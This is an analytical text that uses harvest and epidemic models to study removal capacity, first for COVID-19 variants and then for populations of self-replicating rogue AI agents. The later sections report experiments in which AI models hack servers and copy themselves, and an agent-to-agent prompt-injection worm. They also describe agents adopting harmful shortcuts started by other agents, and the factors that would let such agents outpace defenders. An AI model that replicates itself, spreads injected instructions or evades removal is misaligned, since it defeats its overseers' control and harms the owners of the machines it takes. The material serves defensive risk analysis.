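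Some other estimates are lower. Graham, Sudre and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in symptomatology, reinfection, and transmissibility*, put the increase at 35% (interval 2 to 69%). *Increased transmissibility and global spread of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern*, which pools genomes from many countries, gives 29% (interval 24 to 33%). The estimate also depends on which lineage is used for comparison. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 variant fitness and the impact of interventions in England* gives 71% against the original lineages but 51% against B.1.177, which had itself spread slightly better than the original lineages.

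Travel may have exaggerated Alpha's early advantage. *Spatiotemporal invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 emergence* links about half of the local variation in Alpha's rise in early December to travel from London and to how many people had caught the virus before the lockdown. After mid-December, neither factor predicted its spread. Davies and colleagues also found no substantial differences in social contact between areas where Alpha was common and areas where it was rare. Higher transmissibility is therefore the best explanation for most of the rise, though how much higher is uncertain.

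They also tested whether Alpha might have had shorter generations, which would have made it easier to control by distancing. When two strains are both shrinking with the same reproduction number, the one with shorter generations shrinks faster, so Alpha's share of cases should have dropped under the strict rules of late December. The model with shorter generations fitted the data poorly. A model in which Alpha was more infectious fitted best, though one with a longer infectious period also did well.

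England responded by putting much of the southeast under stay-at-home rules on 20 December and beginning a third national lockdown on 5 January 2021, this time with schools closed. If the earlier rules had held the older strains at exactly 1, an increase of 43 to 90% would have required England to cut the remaining transmission by 30 to 47%. Graham and colleagues found that Rt did fall below 1 during lockdowns, even in regions where Alpha was common, so England could still reach the threshold by closing more, although Alpha had raised it.

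### Omicron under zero-COVID

China's zero-COVID policy aimed to stop every local outbreak through lockdowns, mass testing, contact tracing and compulsory quarantine. It ended in December 2022 with an enormous wave of the Omicron variant. That wave is poor evidence about the variant because the government was lifting the controls at the same time. Outbreaks from before the government relaxed them provide a better comparison.

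Peng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative epidemiology of outbreaks caused by SARS-CoV-2 Delta and Omicron variants*, compared outbreaks of the Delta variant in 2021 with outbreaks of Omicron between March and June 2022. A University of Oxford index of how strict the response was averaged 12% higher during the Omicron period (interval 9 to 15%), but the average Rt was still 0.45 higher (interval 0.38 to 0.52). In the ten provinces that had outbreaks of both variants, it took an average of 32 days to bring Rt below 1 for Omicron, compared with 14 for Delta.

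The variant probably accounts for most of this difference, but not necessarily all of it. The response was stricter on average during Omicron outbreaks, but its peak strictness in those ten provinces was about 4.5% lower. Omicron cases were also harder to find. The share without symptoms rose from about 8% to 52%, though mass testing may account for part of that increase. In harvest-model terms, r rose and q probably fell, so the same number of testers and tracers would have removed infected people more slowly.

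The provinces eventually suppressed these outbreaks. National daily cases fell to 14 on 25 June 2022 but did not reach zero before rising again.

*Effects of public-health measures for zeroing out different SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines 131 Chinese outbreaks between April 2020 and May 2022. It estimates that, across all variants, social distancing reduced Rt by 38%, masks by 30% and contact tracing by 28%. If these effects multiply, the three measures together block about 69% of transmission, which is enough to stop growth for a reproduction number of up to about 3.2. The paper's simulations suggest that tracing and masks can contain an outbreak within 60 days if R0 is below 3. In simulations with an R0 of 13, large cities needed the strictest measures to end an outbreak within three months.

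The relaxation began on 11 November 2022 with 20 measures that narrowed lockdowns and testing. On 7 December the government dropped nearly all the remaining controls. In *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit*, Goldberg, Lin and colleagues (2023) estimated growth in each period by fitting a model to official case counts up to 11 November and to an online survey of 47,897 people on 26 December.

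| Period | Growth per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Last two weeks of zero-COVID | 0.15 | 4.7 days |
| 20 measures, from 11 November | 0.17 | 4.2 days |
| After the full exit, from 7 December | 0.42 | 1.6 days |

Omicron was therefore already spreading across the country before the relaxation, and zero-COVID was not containing it in the policy's last weeks. The reproduction number was about 1.57 (interval 1.49 to 1.59). The relaxation roughly doubled it, to 3.13 (2.66 to 3.27) after the full exit.

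Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the policy was then suppressing 56% of Omicron's transmission, while the ratio of their two reproduction numbers implies about 50%. With a reproduction number of 3.13, stopping growth requires suppressing 68%. In terms of speed, the controls reduced Omicron's growth rate by 0.27 a day. The original strain had grown by 0.29 a day in Wuhan before controls began, so the same reduction would have almost stopped its growth. This comparison is rough because the controls were not purely constant-speed measures.

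The variant may not explain all of the growth before 11 November either. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that people tired of the rules may have stopped following them fully. If so, the effective removal effort had already fallen while the official policy stayed the same. The comparison with Delta in the spring is better evidence for the variant's own effect, although fatigue could have played some part then too.

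Estimates for Beijing suggest that the relaxation played a larger role. *Estimating the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BF.7 in Beijing* (Leung, Lau and colleagues, 2023) found that the reproduction number there had reached 3.44 by 18 November. A week earlier it had been 1.04, according to the South China Morning Post's *Over 90 per cent of people in Beijing will have had Covid*. On these figures, the city's controls were almost enough to keep Omicron cases from growing until the government loosened them.

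Goldberg and colleagues object that this model ties contact between people to the number of subway passengers, which may be a poor guide to infections at home. They had no reliable data for the same weeks, between 11 November and 7 December, so their own model assumes that transmission was no lower than before. The timing of the jump therefore remains uncertain. Beijing could also have been closer to control than the country as a whole.

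These calculations assume each measure has a fixed effect, but in the Chinese outbreaks contact tracing became less effective as the virus spread. Ge and colleagues estimate that tracing reduced Rt by 32% in small, early outbreaks and by only 2% where transmission continued, probably in part because tracers can follow a limited number of cases at once.

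## When removal capacity runs out: quotas, saturation and sudden escape

A contact tracer has to interview each patient, find the patient's contacts and persuade them to stay at home, and can do this for only a limited number of patients a day. Similarly, a security analyst who needs two hours to clean a hijacked server can clean four in a working day, whether 40 servers are hijacked or 40,000.

The effect of this limit on the lake crews depends on how they divide their time. Suppose a crew makes C catches a year, and each catch takes a fraction h of the year to haul in and dispose of. That leaves 1 − Ch of the year for searching. While searching, the crew catches fish at a rate of qN, so C = qN(1 − Ch). Solving for C and multiplying by the number of crews, E, gives:

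removals per year = qEN/(1 + qhN)

When fish are scarce, the crews spend nearly all their time searching, and the formula reduces to qEN, so a fixed effort removes a fixed share of the population, as in the earlier models. When fish are plentiful, the crews spend nearly all their time handling the catch, and removals level off at E/h a year, however large the population grows.

### The fixed quota

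If the crews are always at full capacity, they remove a fixed number, H, each year:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

The first term is the yearly growth of the whole population. It is small when there are few fish to breed and small again when the lake is nearly full. Its maximum is rK/4, at half the carrying capacity. A quota below that maximum equals growth at two population sizes:

N = (K/2)(1 ± √(1 − 4H/rK))

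The population grows between these two sizes and shrinks outside them, so the upper one is a stable equilibrium and the lower one is a breakpoint. A population below the breakpoint dies out, and one above it escapes to the upper equilibrium. As H rises, the two sizes move closer together until they merge at K/2 when H reaches rK/4, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation. Any larger quota eliminates the population from any starting size.

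XYZ Homework's *Harvesting and Bifurcation*, an online textbook chapter, uses a pond with r = 2 and K = 8. A quota of 3 gives equilibria at 2 and 6, which merge at 4 when the quota reaches 4. The chapter warns fishery managers that a stock harvested at just under this quota looks healthy, although one bad season could wipe it out. The same fragility helps a pest controller. At a quota of 3, a single extra cull would have to remove more than two thirds of the settled population to push it below the breakpoint, which is the lower equilibrium. At a quota of 3.9, a cull of about 28% would be enough, and the ordinary quota would then eliminate the remaining population.

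The breakpoint explains what happened in the lake when the town set a quota of 100 fish a year with 350 left. For a small quota, the breakpoint is close to H/r, which is 500 fish at 20% growth and 250 at 40%. At 20% growth, the 350 fish would have been below the breakpoint and the quota would have eliminated them, but at 40% they were above it and escaped.

The quota needed to eliminate a population, whatever its starting size, depends on K, unlike the critical effort r/q. A lake that can feed 100,000 fish needs a quota of more than 5,000 a year at 20% growth, and a lake twice the size needs more than 10,000. The hardware argument in the botnet dispute is stronger if defenders can remove only a fixed number of agents a day, because a swarm with few machines to run on cannot grow fast enough to offset even a modest quota.

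### Removal that saturates

A pure quota is unrealistic for small populations, because crews cannot catch 100 fish a year when only ten are left. The full formula avoids this. With m = qE and D = 1/(qh), the model becomes:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − mN/(1 + N/D)

Here m is the removal rate for a very small population, and D is the population size at which removal per head has halved, because the crews now spend half their time handling the catch. Total removals approach a ceiling of mD a year. Growth equals removal when

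(1 − N/K)(1 + N/D) = m/r

If D is 0.1K and m is twice r, this equation has two solutions: a breakpoint at 0.13K and a stable escaped population at 0.77K. The table shows what happens when only r rises.

| Rise in r | m/r | Breakpoint | Escaped population |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.13K | 0.77K |
| 10% | 1.82 | 0.10K | 0.80K |
| 25% | 1.60 | 0.07K | 0.83K |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.039K | 0.86K |
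| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90K |

With proportional removal, the crews could eliminate the population as long as r had not doubled. Saturation makes them lose control earlier unless the population is tiny. A population at 0.05K escapes once r has risen by about 40%, and even the smallest population escapes once r has doubled.

The escape also speeds up. Suppose r has risen by half, from 0.5 to 0.75 a year, and the population stands at 0.05K. The population grows by only about 5% a year at first, but removal per head falls as numbers rise, so the growth rate reaches 22% a year at 0.13K and peaks at about 28% near 0.27K. The population takes eight and a half years to grow from 0.05K to 0.13K, then about five more to reach half of K. Under proportional removal, growth per head would have slowed throughout as crowding increased.

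### Why restoring the old conditions is not enough

Suppose r returns to its old value, so that m is again twice r. If this happens within the first eight years, the population is still below the old breakpoint of 0.13K and dies out. If it happens later, the population settles at 0.77K. The crews are the same size as before and the fish breed no faster, but each fish's risk of capture is now about a ninth of what it would be in a nearly empty lake. Likewise, if the town temporarily cuts the budget and halves m for long enough, restoring the old budget cannot undo the escape.

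Physicists and ecologists call this hysteresis: the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions. In this example, m has to exceed r to keep a very small population from growing, but it has to exceed about three times r to bring down one that has already escaped. The general formula for the second threshold is:

m/r = (1 + D/K)²/(4D/K)

With D at 0.1K this is 3.03. The town would therefore need about 51% more crews than before the escape, or a value of r about 34% lower. It could return to the old conditions once the population was back below 0.13K. If D is larger than K, there is no breakpoint and no hysteresis, because the lake fills up before the crews are badly overloaded.

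Improvements that seem equally good differ greatly in their effects once the population has escaped. The table compares three of them, with r at its old value.

| Change | Breakpoint | Escaped population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13K | 0.77K |
| Crews find fish twice as easily (q doubles) | 0.20K | 0.75K |
| Twice as many crews (E doubles) | None | Dies out |
| Crews handle each fish in half the time (h halves) | None | Dies out |

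Better detection raises the breakpoint, so it helps keep a small population small. But it hardly affects an escaped population, because crews who already have more fish than they can handle gain little from finding them faster. Halving the handling time has the opposite weakness, because it leaves m unchanged and the smallest populations still escape as soon as r exceeds m.

### Infections that persist below the threshold

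Epidemiologists began to study limited treatment capacity after the 2003 SARS outbreak, according to *Analysis of SIR epidemic models with nonlinear incidence rate and treatment* (Hu, Ma and Ruan, 2012). Cases in Beijing had risen so quickly that the government set up a special hospital for them.

In *Bifurcations in an epidemic model with constant removal rate of the infectives* (2004), Wang and Ruan assumed that hospitals remove a fixed quota of infected people per day as long as any remain. For some parameter values, the outcome depended on the starting state. They also found that a health service may need less capacity than the quota model suggests. Their model includes immunity, and its high-infection equilibrium can be unstable, so the disease does not necessarily stay at that level even when the equilibrium exists.

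Wang then made the assumption more realistic for small outbreaks. In *Backward bifurcation of an epidemic model with treatment* (2006), treatment rises in proportion to the number of infected people until the hospitals are full, and then stays constant. *Backward bifurcation of an epidemic model with saturated treatment function* (Zhang and Liu, 2008) replaced this sharp limit with a smooth curve of the same form as the saturating removal above.

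The backward bifurcation in both titles is the epidemic version of the breakpoint. It means a high level of infection can persist even when the reproduction number is below 1, which is impossible in the SIS model with proportional removal. Small outbreaks die out under the same conditions, so health workers who check only that the number is below 1 may wrongly conclude that a large outbreak will end.

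There is no contradiction, because the reproduction number describes the first few cases, when every patient gets prompt treatment. Most of these papers use the symbol R0 for this number, but it includes the effect of treatment, so it corresponds to Rc here.

*Dynamics of an SIS epidemic model with general incidence rate and treatment* (Zhang and Liu, 2007) works through a case close to the harvest model, because people gain no immunity. If we leave out deaths from the disease, its numbers describe a town of 1,000 people whose health service is full when 50 are infected. With Rc at 0.63, an outbreak of fewer than about 110 people dies out, but a larger one grows until about 570 are infected. To end the larger outbreak by reducing transmission alone, the town would have to bring Rc below about 0.48.

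The treatment capacity needed depends on the disease. Gion and Saito (2021), in *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment*, model an illness for which only severe cases need treatment. With their illustrative parameters, infection can persist at an R0 below 1 if capacity is less than about 5.5 patients. With room for only four, a high level of infection can persist at any R0 above 0.92. With room for ten, infection cannot persist below 1, but it jumps to a higher level when R0 rises to 1.29 and does not drop back until R0 falls to 1.20 (hysteresis). With room for 40, the jump disappears.

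Some of the more dramatic results depend on odd parameters. *Rich Dynamics of an Epidemic Model with Saturation Recovery* (Wan and Cui, 2013) gives an example in which the reproduction number is 0.50, yet about 401 people can stay infected. The breakpoint is 0.011 of a person, so a single case is far above it. It is this low because the model assumes that treatment reaches half its maximum when only a hundredth of a person is infected. A reproduction number calculated for outbreaks smaller than one person has no practical meaning, so the example is better read as a warning about the formula than as a likely epidemic.

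### Test-trace-and-isolate in Germany

Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021) modelled limited capacity in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, using parameters based on Germany in the summer of 2020. They divided infected people into a traced group, who mostly isolate, and a hidden group, who do not know they are infected and behave like everyone else. The hidden reproduction number is the average number of people someone in the hidden group infects.

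Contreras and colleagues assume by default that each day one in ten people who have symptoms and are willing to be tested takes a test, and that tracers find two thirds of the people whom those patients infected. Testing and tracing together can control the virus if the hidden reproduction number is below about 1.9 (interval 1.42 to 2.70), but testing alone can do so only below about 1.4 (1.23 to 1.69). They set the number at 1.8 to match a summer in which German infections stayed roughly constant. Testing alone is not enough at that value, so control depends on the tracers keeping up.

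They assumed that tracers could find at most 300 infected contacts a day. Tracers reach this limit when the country records 718 new cases a day. Three hundred a day is less than one for each of Germany's roughly 400 health departments, but tracers also have to find and counsel many contacts who turn out not to be infected.

They then simulated 4,000 infected travellers returning from holiday, most of them within a week. The tracers coped, and cases slowly returned to their earlier level. When Contreras and colleagues lowered the limit to 470 recorded cases a day, the same travellers set off an uncontrolled outbreak, although nobody's behaviour had changed. The system could absorb a single smaller wave of 3,331 infected travellers, but the second wave overwhelmed it when waves came every six weeks, and it failed after the third when they came every three months.

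A slightly higher growth rate had the same effect with a long delay. When Contreras and colleagues raised the hidden reproduction number from 1.8 to 2.0, cases grew slowly for about 100 days until they exceeded the tracing limit, and then growth accelerated steeply.

The model may understate the problem, because its tracers keep finding 300 infected contacts a day however many cases there are. In practice, as Contreras and colleagues note, an overloaded service falls behind, and once the delay exceeds the roughly four days between one infection and the next, tracing comes too late to prevent many infections. An overloaded service might therefore remove fewer people than one that is busy but keeping up, whereas in both the quota and the saturation formula, removals never fall as cases rise.

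Their follow-up paper, *Low case numbers enable long-term stable pandemic control without lockdowns* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2020), quantifies the hysteresis. It estimates that people can have up to 61% of their pre-pandemic contacts (interval 47 to 76%) without losing control while tracers can keep up, but only 42% (38 to 47%) once cases exceed tracing capacity. A country at 60% could therefore be stable for months, then lose control under the same rules if one bad week pushed cases above that capacity.

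In the simulations, a four-week lockdown that cut contacts to 25% brought cases back under control, and contacts could then return to 60%. A slightly weaker lockdown failed. If the lockdown began as soon as cases passed the limit, instead of four weeks later, a few days were enough.

These simulations assume a capacity limit, so they show that escape is plausible but not that it happened. In many European countries, cases rose slowly in the summer of 2020 and then surged in the autumn, as the model would predict, but colder weather and changes in behaviour could also explain this. Ge and colleagues found that tracing had much less effect in sustained outbreaks, which is more direct evidence that removal saturates, though their data come from China and do not identify a breakpoint.

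Modellers also disagree about how abrupt the change is. *Collapse transition in epidemic spreading subject to detection with limited resources* (Lamata-Otín, Reyna-Lara and colleagues, 2023) finds a second threshold above R0 = 1, at which the detection system collapses and the infection spreads freely. According to *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* (2020), the share of people infected jumps when conditions barely cross a threshold, and cases grow faster than exponentially for a time. But in *Explosive Transitions in Epidemic Dynamics* (2022), the total number infected rises steeply without a jump, even with a hard limit on capacity, and a gradual limit makes the curve smoother. A planner would find a steep rise nearly as bad as a jump, but the difference matters more afterwards, because a steep rise without hysteresis reverses when conditions improve.

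### How to tell which kind of removal applies

A controller can find out by plotting removals per head against population size while holding effort constant. The table gives invented yearly removals for three teams, with the share of the population removed in brackets.

| Population | Fixed share | Fixed quota | Saturating removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1,000 (100%) | 273 (27%) |
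| 5,000 | 1,000 (20%) | 1,000 (20%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 1,000 (10%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| 30,000 | 6,000 (20%) | 1,000 (3%) | 2,250 (7.5%) |

At a population of 5,000, nobody could tell the teams apart. At 30,000, the first removes six times as many as the second.

When removal saturates, dividing the population N by yearly removals gives 1/m + N/(mD). Plotted against N, this is a straight line, and its intercept and slope can be used to estimate m and the ceiling on yearly removals, mD. For the third team, the line starts at 3.33 and rises by 1 for every 3,000 fish, so m is 0.3 a year, mD is 3,000 removals a year and D is 10,000 fish.

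The population figures have to come from a separate survey, because estimating them from the catch would assume the relationship the plot is meant to test. The controller also has to correct for changes in effort. If the town hires more crews whenever fish numbers rise, removal per head may look constant even though every crew is overloaded. A fall in removal per head could also mean that the fish have learned to avoid the nets. If so, it should stay low after the population shrinks, whereas it should recover if the crews were only overloaded.

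A team that has only faced a small population can learn little from the plot. At a tenth of D, removal per head is only 9% below its maximum, a difference that ordinary variation could easily hide. Backlogs are a better guide. If known targets wait longer and longer for removal, or staff have no idle time even in quiet weeks, the team is near its ceiling. It can also estimate that ceiling by timing one removal and calculating how many it could complete in a week, or by running a drill with many simulated targets at once.

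The lack of a backlog is weaker evidence, because a queue contains only the targets that somebody has found. If testing or detection is the bottleneck, the removal staff may have time to spare while the hidden population grows. In the follow-up paper's simulations, the number of hidden infections per isolated infection rose after cases passed the limit. A controller therefore needs occasional random checks of people or machines that nobody suspects, to see how many targets the team is missing.

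## Writing the growth and loss terms for a population of AI agents

Fisheries scientists can estimate the growth rate r from years of catch records, and epidemiologists can estimate it from case counts. Nobody has such records for rogue AI agents, so an analyst has to estimate r from how often agents try to add members, how often they succeed, how many they add each time, and how many the population loses over the same period. Crawley and Tanaka published a model of this kind in October 2026.

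### What to count

The unit in the growth and loss terms is one active AI system, with its model, tools, memory and budget, that can help add more units. A hijacked server or a copied model file is not a unit until an agent runs on it and takes part in adding more. Moving or restarting an agent does not add a unit, and a controlling agent with several subagents counts as one unit if they act as one system.

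Defenders' logs usually list machines or accounts, so a count based on them can be higher or lower than the number of agents. A hundred hijacked servers might hold ten working agents, while a single stolen API key might be used to run 500.

### Agents that work alone

In the simplest version, every unit makes one attempt to add more units in each interval of length T. The attempt succeeds with probability s, and a success adds k units on average. Over the same interval the population loses a share u of its units. A population of N units therefore gains ksN and loses uN per interval, and its growth per head is:

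(ks − u)/T

The paper uses q for the chance of success, but q already stands for catchability here. The lowercase k is unrelated to the carrying capacity, K.

The loss share u covers both removal by defenders and losses that would happen anyway, such as those from exhausted budgets and expired credentials. We have to separate these two kinds of loss to get r and m. Suppose T is one day, k is 2, the population loses 4% of its agents a day without any defenders, and defenders shut down another 16%. Then u is 0.20, r is 2s − 0.04 a day and m is 0.16 a day. The population shrinks by 4% a day if s is 0.08 and grows by 4% a day if s is 0.12.

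A fixed u stops holding the population down once s exceeds u/k, which is 0.10 in this example. The reproduction number, Rc, gives the same threshold. A unit lasts T/u on average, or five days, and adds ks/T units a day, so Rc = ks/u, which exceeds 1 when s exceeds u/k.

This condition does not depend on the population's size. A population of ten agents and one of ten thousand grow or shrink at the same rate, as in the harvest model without crowding.

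### Agents that cooperate

The result changes if agents pool their discoveries. In the cooperative version, all N units work on one joint attempt per interval, and the attempt's chance of success, s(N), rises with N.

To work out how fast it rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work by the number of branches. They assume that it also solves a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise have failed. Suppose each step has two branches and each extra level solves 2.4% of the remaining failures. Twice as many agents can do twice the work, which buys one more level, so every doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by 2.4%. In general:

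s(N) = 1 − (1 − s₀)(N/N₀)^(−g)

Here s₀ is the chance of success at a population size N₀ that somebody has tested, and g is the collaboration gain. A cut of 2.4% per doubling corresponds to a g of 0.035. Growth per head is now (ks(N) − u)/T, which is zero at the breakpoint:

N = N₀[(1 − s₀)/(1 − u/k)]^(1/g)

A population can cross the breakpoint by adding members, even if no agent becomes more capable. A population with such a breakpoint has a strong Allee effect, which the harvest model left out. The idea goes back to experiments such as one in 1932, when Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. In the weak form of the effect, larger groups grow faster per member but small ones still grow, so there is no breakpoint.

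In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of joint attempts, u/k is 0.20 and g is 0.035. These values put the breakpoint at about 463 units. A laboratory that tested up to 16 agents would see a population that could not sustain itself, but a population of 500 of the same agents would grow. In the table, one number changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Breakpoint (units) |
|---|---|
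| None | 463 |
| 16 agents succeed in 12% of attempts | 244 |
| 16 agents succeed in 15% of attempts | 90 |
| u/k is 0.25 | 2,900 |
| u/k is 0.30 | 21,000 |
| g is 0.025 | 1,800 |
| g is 0.069 | 88 |

The breakpoint is so sensitive to improvements by either side because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/g, which is about 29 in the example. If defenders raise u by a tenth, the breakpoint roughly doubles, to about 950. If a new model raises the success chance of 16 agents from 0.10 to 0.12, the breakpoint nearly halves. A population of 300 that was shrinking by 1.2% per interval (with k at 1) then starts to grow by 0.6%, without any change in the defenders' effort or the number of agents.

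A population just above the breakpoint grows slowly. With k at 1, a population at twice the breakpoint grows by about 1.9% per interval and takes about 25 intervals to double. Defenders who noticed the growth at that stage might still have time to respond, depending on whether an interval is an hour or a week.

This model has a breakpoint because additions per head rise as the population grows, whereas the previous section's model had one because removal per head fell. Crawley and Tanaka keep the loss share constant, but if defenders' capacity also saturates, the two effects reinforce each other. If removal per head in the example follows the saturation formula and halves by the time the population reaches 5,000 units, the breakpoint falls from 463 to about 310, because the defenders are already slightly overloaded at a few hundred units.

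### How much weight the breakpoint can bear

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, not meant for precise predictions. Nobody has measured s, k, u or T for a population of agents that adds its own members, so the figure of 463 units illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate.

A little evidence supports the collaboration gain. OpenAI published results for its GPT-5.6 Sol model working in groups of 1, 4 and 16 on a benchmark that requires agents to write working exploits for known software flaws. The fitted gain ranges from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. The last two rows of the table use these two values, so results from one model on one benchmark give breakpoints that differ twentyfold. On a benchmark of difficult web searches, the fitted gains are higher, from 0.11 to 0.33. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and neither benchmark tests whether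 agents can add members to a population.

Growth also depends on how well large groups work together. If useful work grows more slowly than the group, in proportion to N^0.72, the breakpoint rises from 463 to about 1,700. If a shared message channel or a coordinating agent becomes a bottleneck, work levels off as the group grows. In one such case the breakpoint is about 550, but a population of any size shrinks if g is below about 0.026. If congestion makes very large groups less effective than medium-sized ones, and the agents cannot avoid it by splitting up, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

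A less obvious but more important assumption in the model is that a successful joint attempt adds kN units, so a group ten times larger gains ten times as many from one success. That is plausible if the agents discover a flaw that each of them can then use on a different machine. But if a success gives access to one server with room for a fixed number of agents, additions per agent fall as the group grows. The population then levels off, and cooperation doesn't cause a takeoff.

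The theory is therefore good evidence that a test on a few agents cannot prove a large population safe, but it is a poor guide to where the danger begins. Deployments are already much larger than the tests. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to enlarge their deployments gradually and measure the success chance as they do so.

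### Which terms better models can change

More capable agents should succeed more often, but s cannot exceed 1. In the example of agents working alone, the growth rate r is 2s − 0.04 a day, and it rises with s as follows.

| Chance of success, s | r per day |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 1.56 |
| 1.00 | 1.96 |

The first doubling of s from 0.05 nearly triples r, because losses that happen anyway offset a large part of the additions when s is small. Later doublings roughly double r, until s reaches its ceiling after just over four doublings in total. By then r has risen about 33-fold, so a defender with a fixed budget would have lost control long before s reached the ceiling.

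Better agents might also avoid losses by managing their budgets or hiding from defenders. This gain is limited too, because u cannot fall below zero. In the example, avoiding every loss would add only 0.20 a day to growth per head.

If r keeps rising after that, agents must be making attempts faster or adding more units per success. Both have practical limits, but neither has a fixed mathematical maximum. The number added per success, k, depends partly on hardware. A server with eight graphics processors can hold four copies of a model that needs two processors, or eight copies of an equally good model that needs one. Smaller, more efficient models can therefore raise k even if agents get no better at breaking in.

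Faster attempts lower the breakpoint sharply, because defenders who shut down a constant share of agents per day remove only half as many per interval if the interval is halved. In the cooperative example, halving T while daily removal stays the same reduces u/k from 0.20 to 0.10 and the breakpoint from 463 units to 16. Shortening T by only 10% lowers the breakpoint to about 230.

When an agent replicates by copying its model file, the transfer time limits how fast it can spread. A 119-gigabyte file takes at least 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. This limit does not apply to agents running on stolen API keys, because they have no model file to send.

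### The AgentWorm projection

Agents can also grow in number by recruiting AI systems that are already running, which resembles infection more than breeding. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested on isolated networks whether malicious instructions could pass from agent to agent on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. The instructions took hold in 40% of attempts against agents running the most resistant of five AI models and in 84% against the least resistant.

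They then projected the spread with an SIS model, in which a cleaned-up agent can be reinfected. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per interaction cycle and so infects between 2.0 and 4.2 of them. They call this number R0 and write that any value above 1 guarantees an outbreak.

A reproduction number should count all the infections one agent causes before somebody cleans it up, but this one counts only those in a single cycle, so 1 is not the threshold for spread. In the same model, an infection with a value of 0.63 still spreads if owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, and one with a value of 1.2 dies out if they clean up 60%.

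The paper gives a second ratio that does have its threshold at 1. It divides the rate of spread, ln(1 + new infections per cycle), by the clean-up rate, −ln(1 − share cleaned per cycle). Because it includes clean-up, it corresponds to Rc. The first two rows of the table show the paper's scenarios, and the other two apply the formula to faster clean-up.

| Share cleaned up per cycle | Rc | Share infected in the long run |
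|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21–32 | 95–97% |
| 50% | 1.6–2.4 | 37–58% |
| 70% | 0.9–1.4 | 0–27% |
| 85% | 0.6–0.9 | 0 |

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the infection dies out once owners clean up between 67% and 81% of infected agents per cycle, depending on the AI model. Their conclusion that more frequent clean-up alone cannot prevent a large outbreak is therefore too strong. Whether anyone could work that fast depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection does not specify in hours or days.

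The 70% row is another case where a fixed effort fails. That clean-up rate ends the infection if all the agents run the most resistant model, but leaves 27% of them infected if they all run the least resistant one.

The projection probably overstates how fast the infection would spread outside the laboratory. It gives every agent the same number of contacts. Zhang and colleagues also expect lower success in real channels, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice something odd. Their tests suggest an easier remedy than constant cleaning. Running the agents' tools in a sealed-off environment stopped the infection completely, but none of the 14 active deployments whose settings they found online had this turned on.

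Recruitment needs a first infected agent, which can arise without an attacker. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent that invents a forbidden shortcut from one that adopts a shortcut another agent began. They tested four AI systems on 20 scenarios. The agents took harmful actions in 0 to 5% of cases on ordinary tasks, and in 40 to 95% of cases when they had to continue work that another agent had already steered in a harmful direction.

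In the harvest model, agents that go wrong on their own correspond to fish that swim in from a neighbouring lake. Even very rare arrivals can therefore sustain a sizeable population when s is just below u/k. Wu and colleagues measured how readily agents adopt a bad plan, but did not demonstrate a chain of infections or measure how often the first infection occurs.

### What replication tests measure

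Several groups have measured how often AI agents succeed at some of the steps needed to copy themselves. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five models on RepliBench, which covers 20 families of tasks that an agent would need to do to replicate. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families.

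That measure would overstate s. A 50% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries requires a success rate of only about 7% per try. And RepliBench tests the component tasks separately, as UK AISI explains. An agent that succeeded at each of five steps 80% of the time would complete all five in only about a third of its attempts.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process. An attempt counted as a success if the agent broke into a deliberately vulnerable server and left a working copy of an AI model there. The Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight Qwen model because they had no access to their own files.

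| Model | Success rate when the model did not refuse | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Most of these rates come from a few dozen runs each, but the jump from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance, and it took only nine months. Companies have released stronger models since, so current rates are probably higher.

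A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. If each agent running Qwen3.5-122B made one attempt an hour, succeeded 19% of the time and was never shut down, the population would double every four hours. The test conditions explain much of why nobody has seen anything like that outside a laboratory.

Air and colleagues gave the agent the address of its target. Each target had one easy flaw, no defences, and hardware that could run the model. On the internet, an agent would have to find such machines itself, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck. The search would make T longer and s smaller. Nobody removed the copies in their experiment, so it can't be used to estimate u.

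Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred machines an agent tries is as easy as the laboratory's. The success chance falls from 19% to 0.19%, and with one attempt an hour each agent adds about 4.6% to the population per day. Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intruder. If defenders removed agents at a steady rate matching that median, they would remove about 6.9% a day, and the population would shrink. If one machine in fifty were as easy, agents would add 9.1% a day and the population would grow. The laboratory result is consistent with either outcome because nobody has measured the share of suitable machines.

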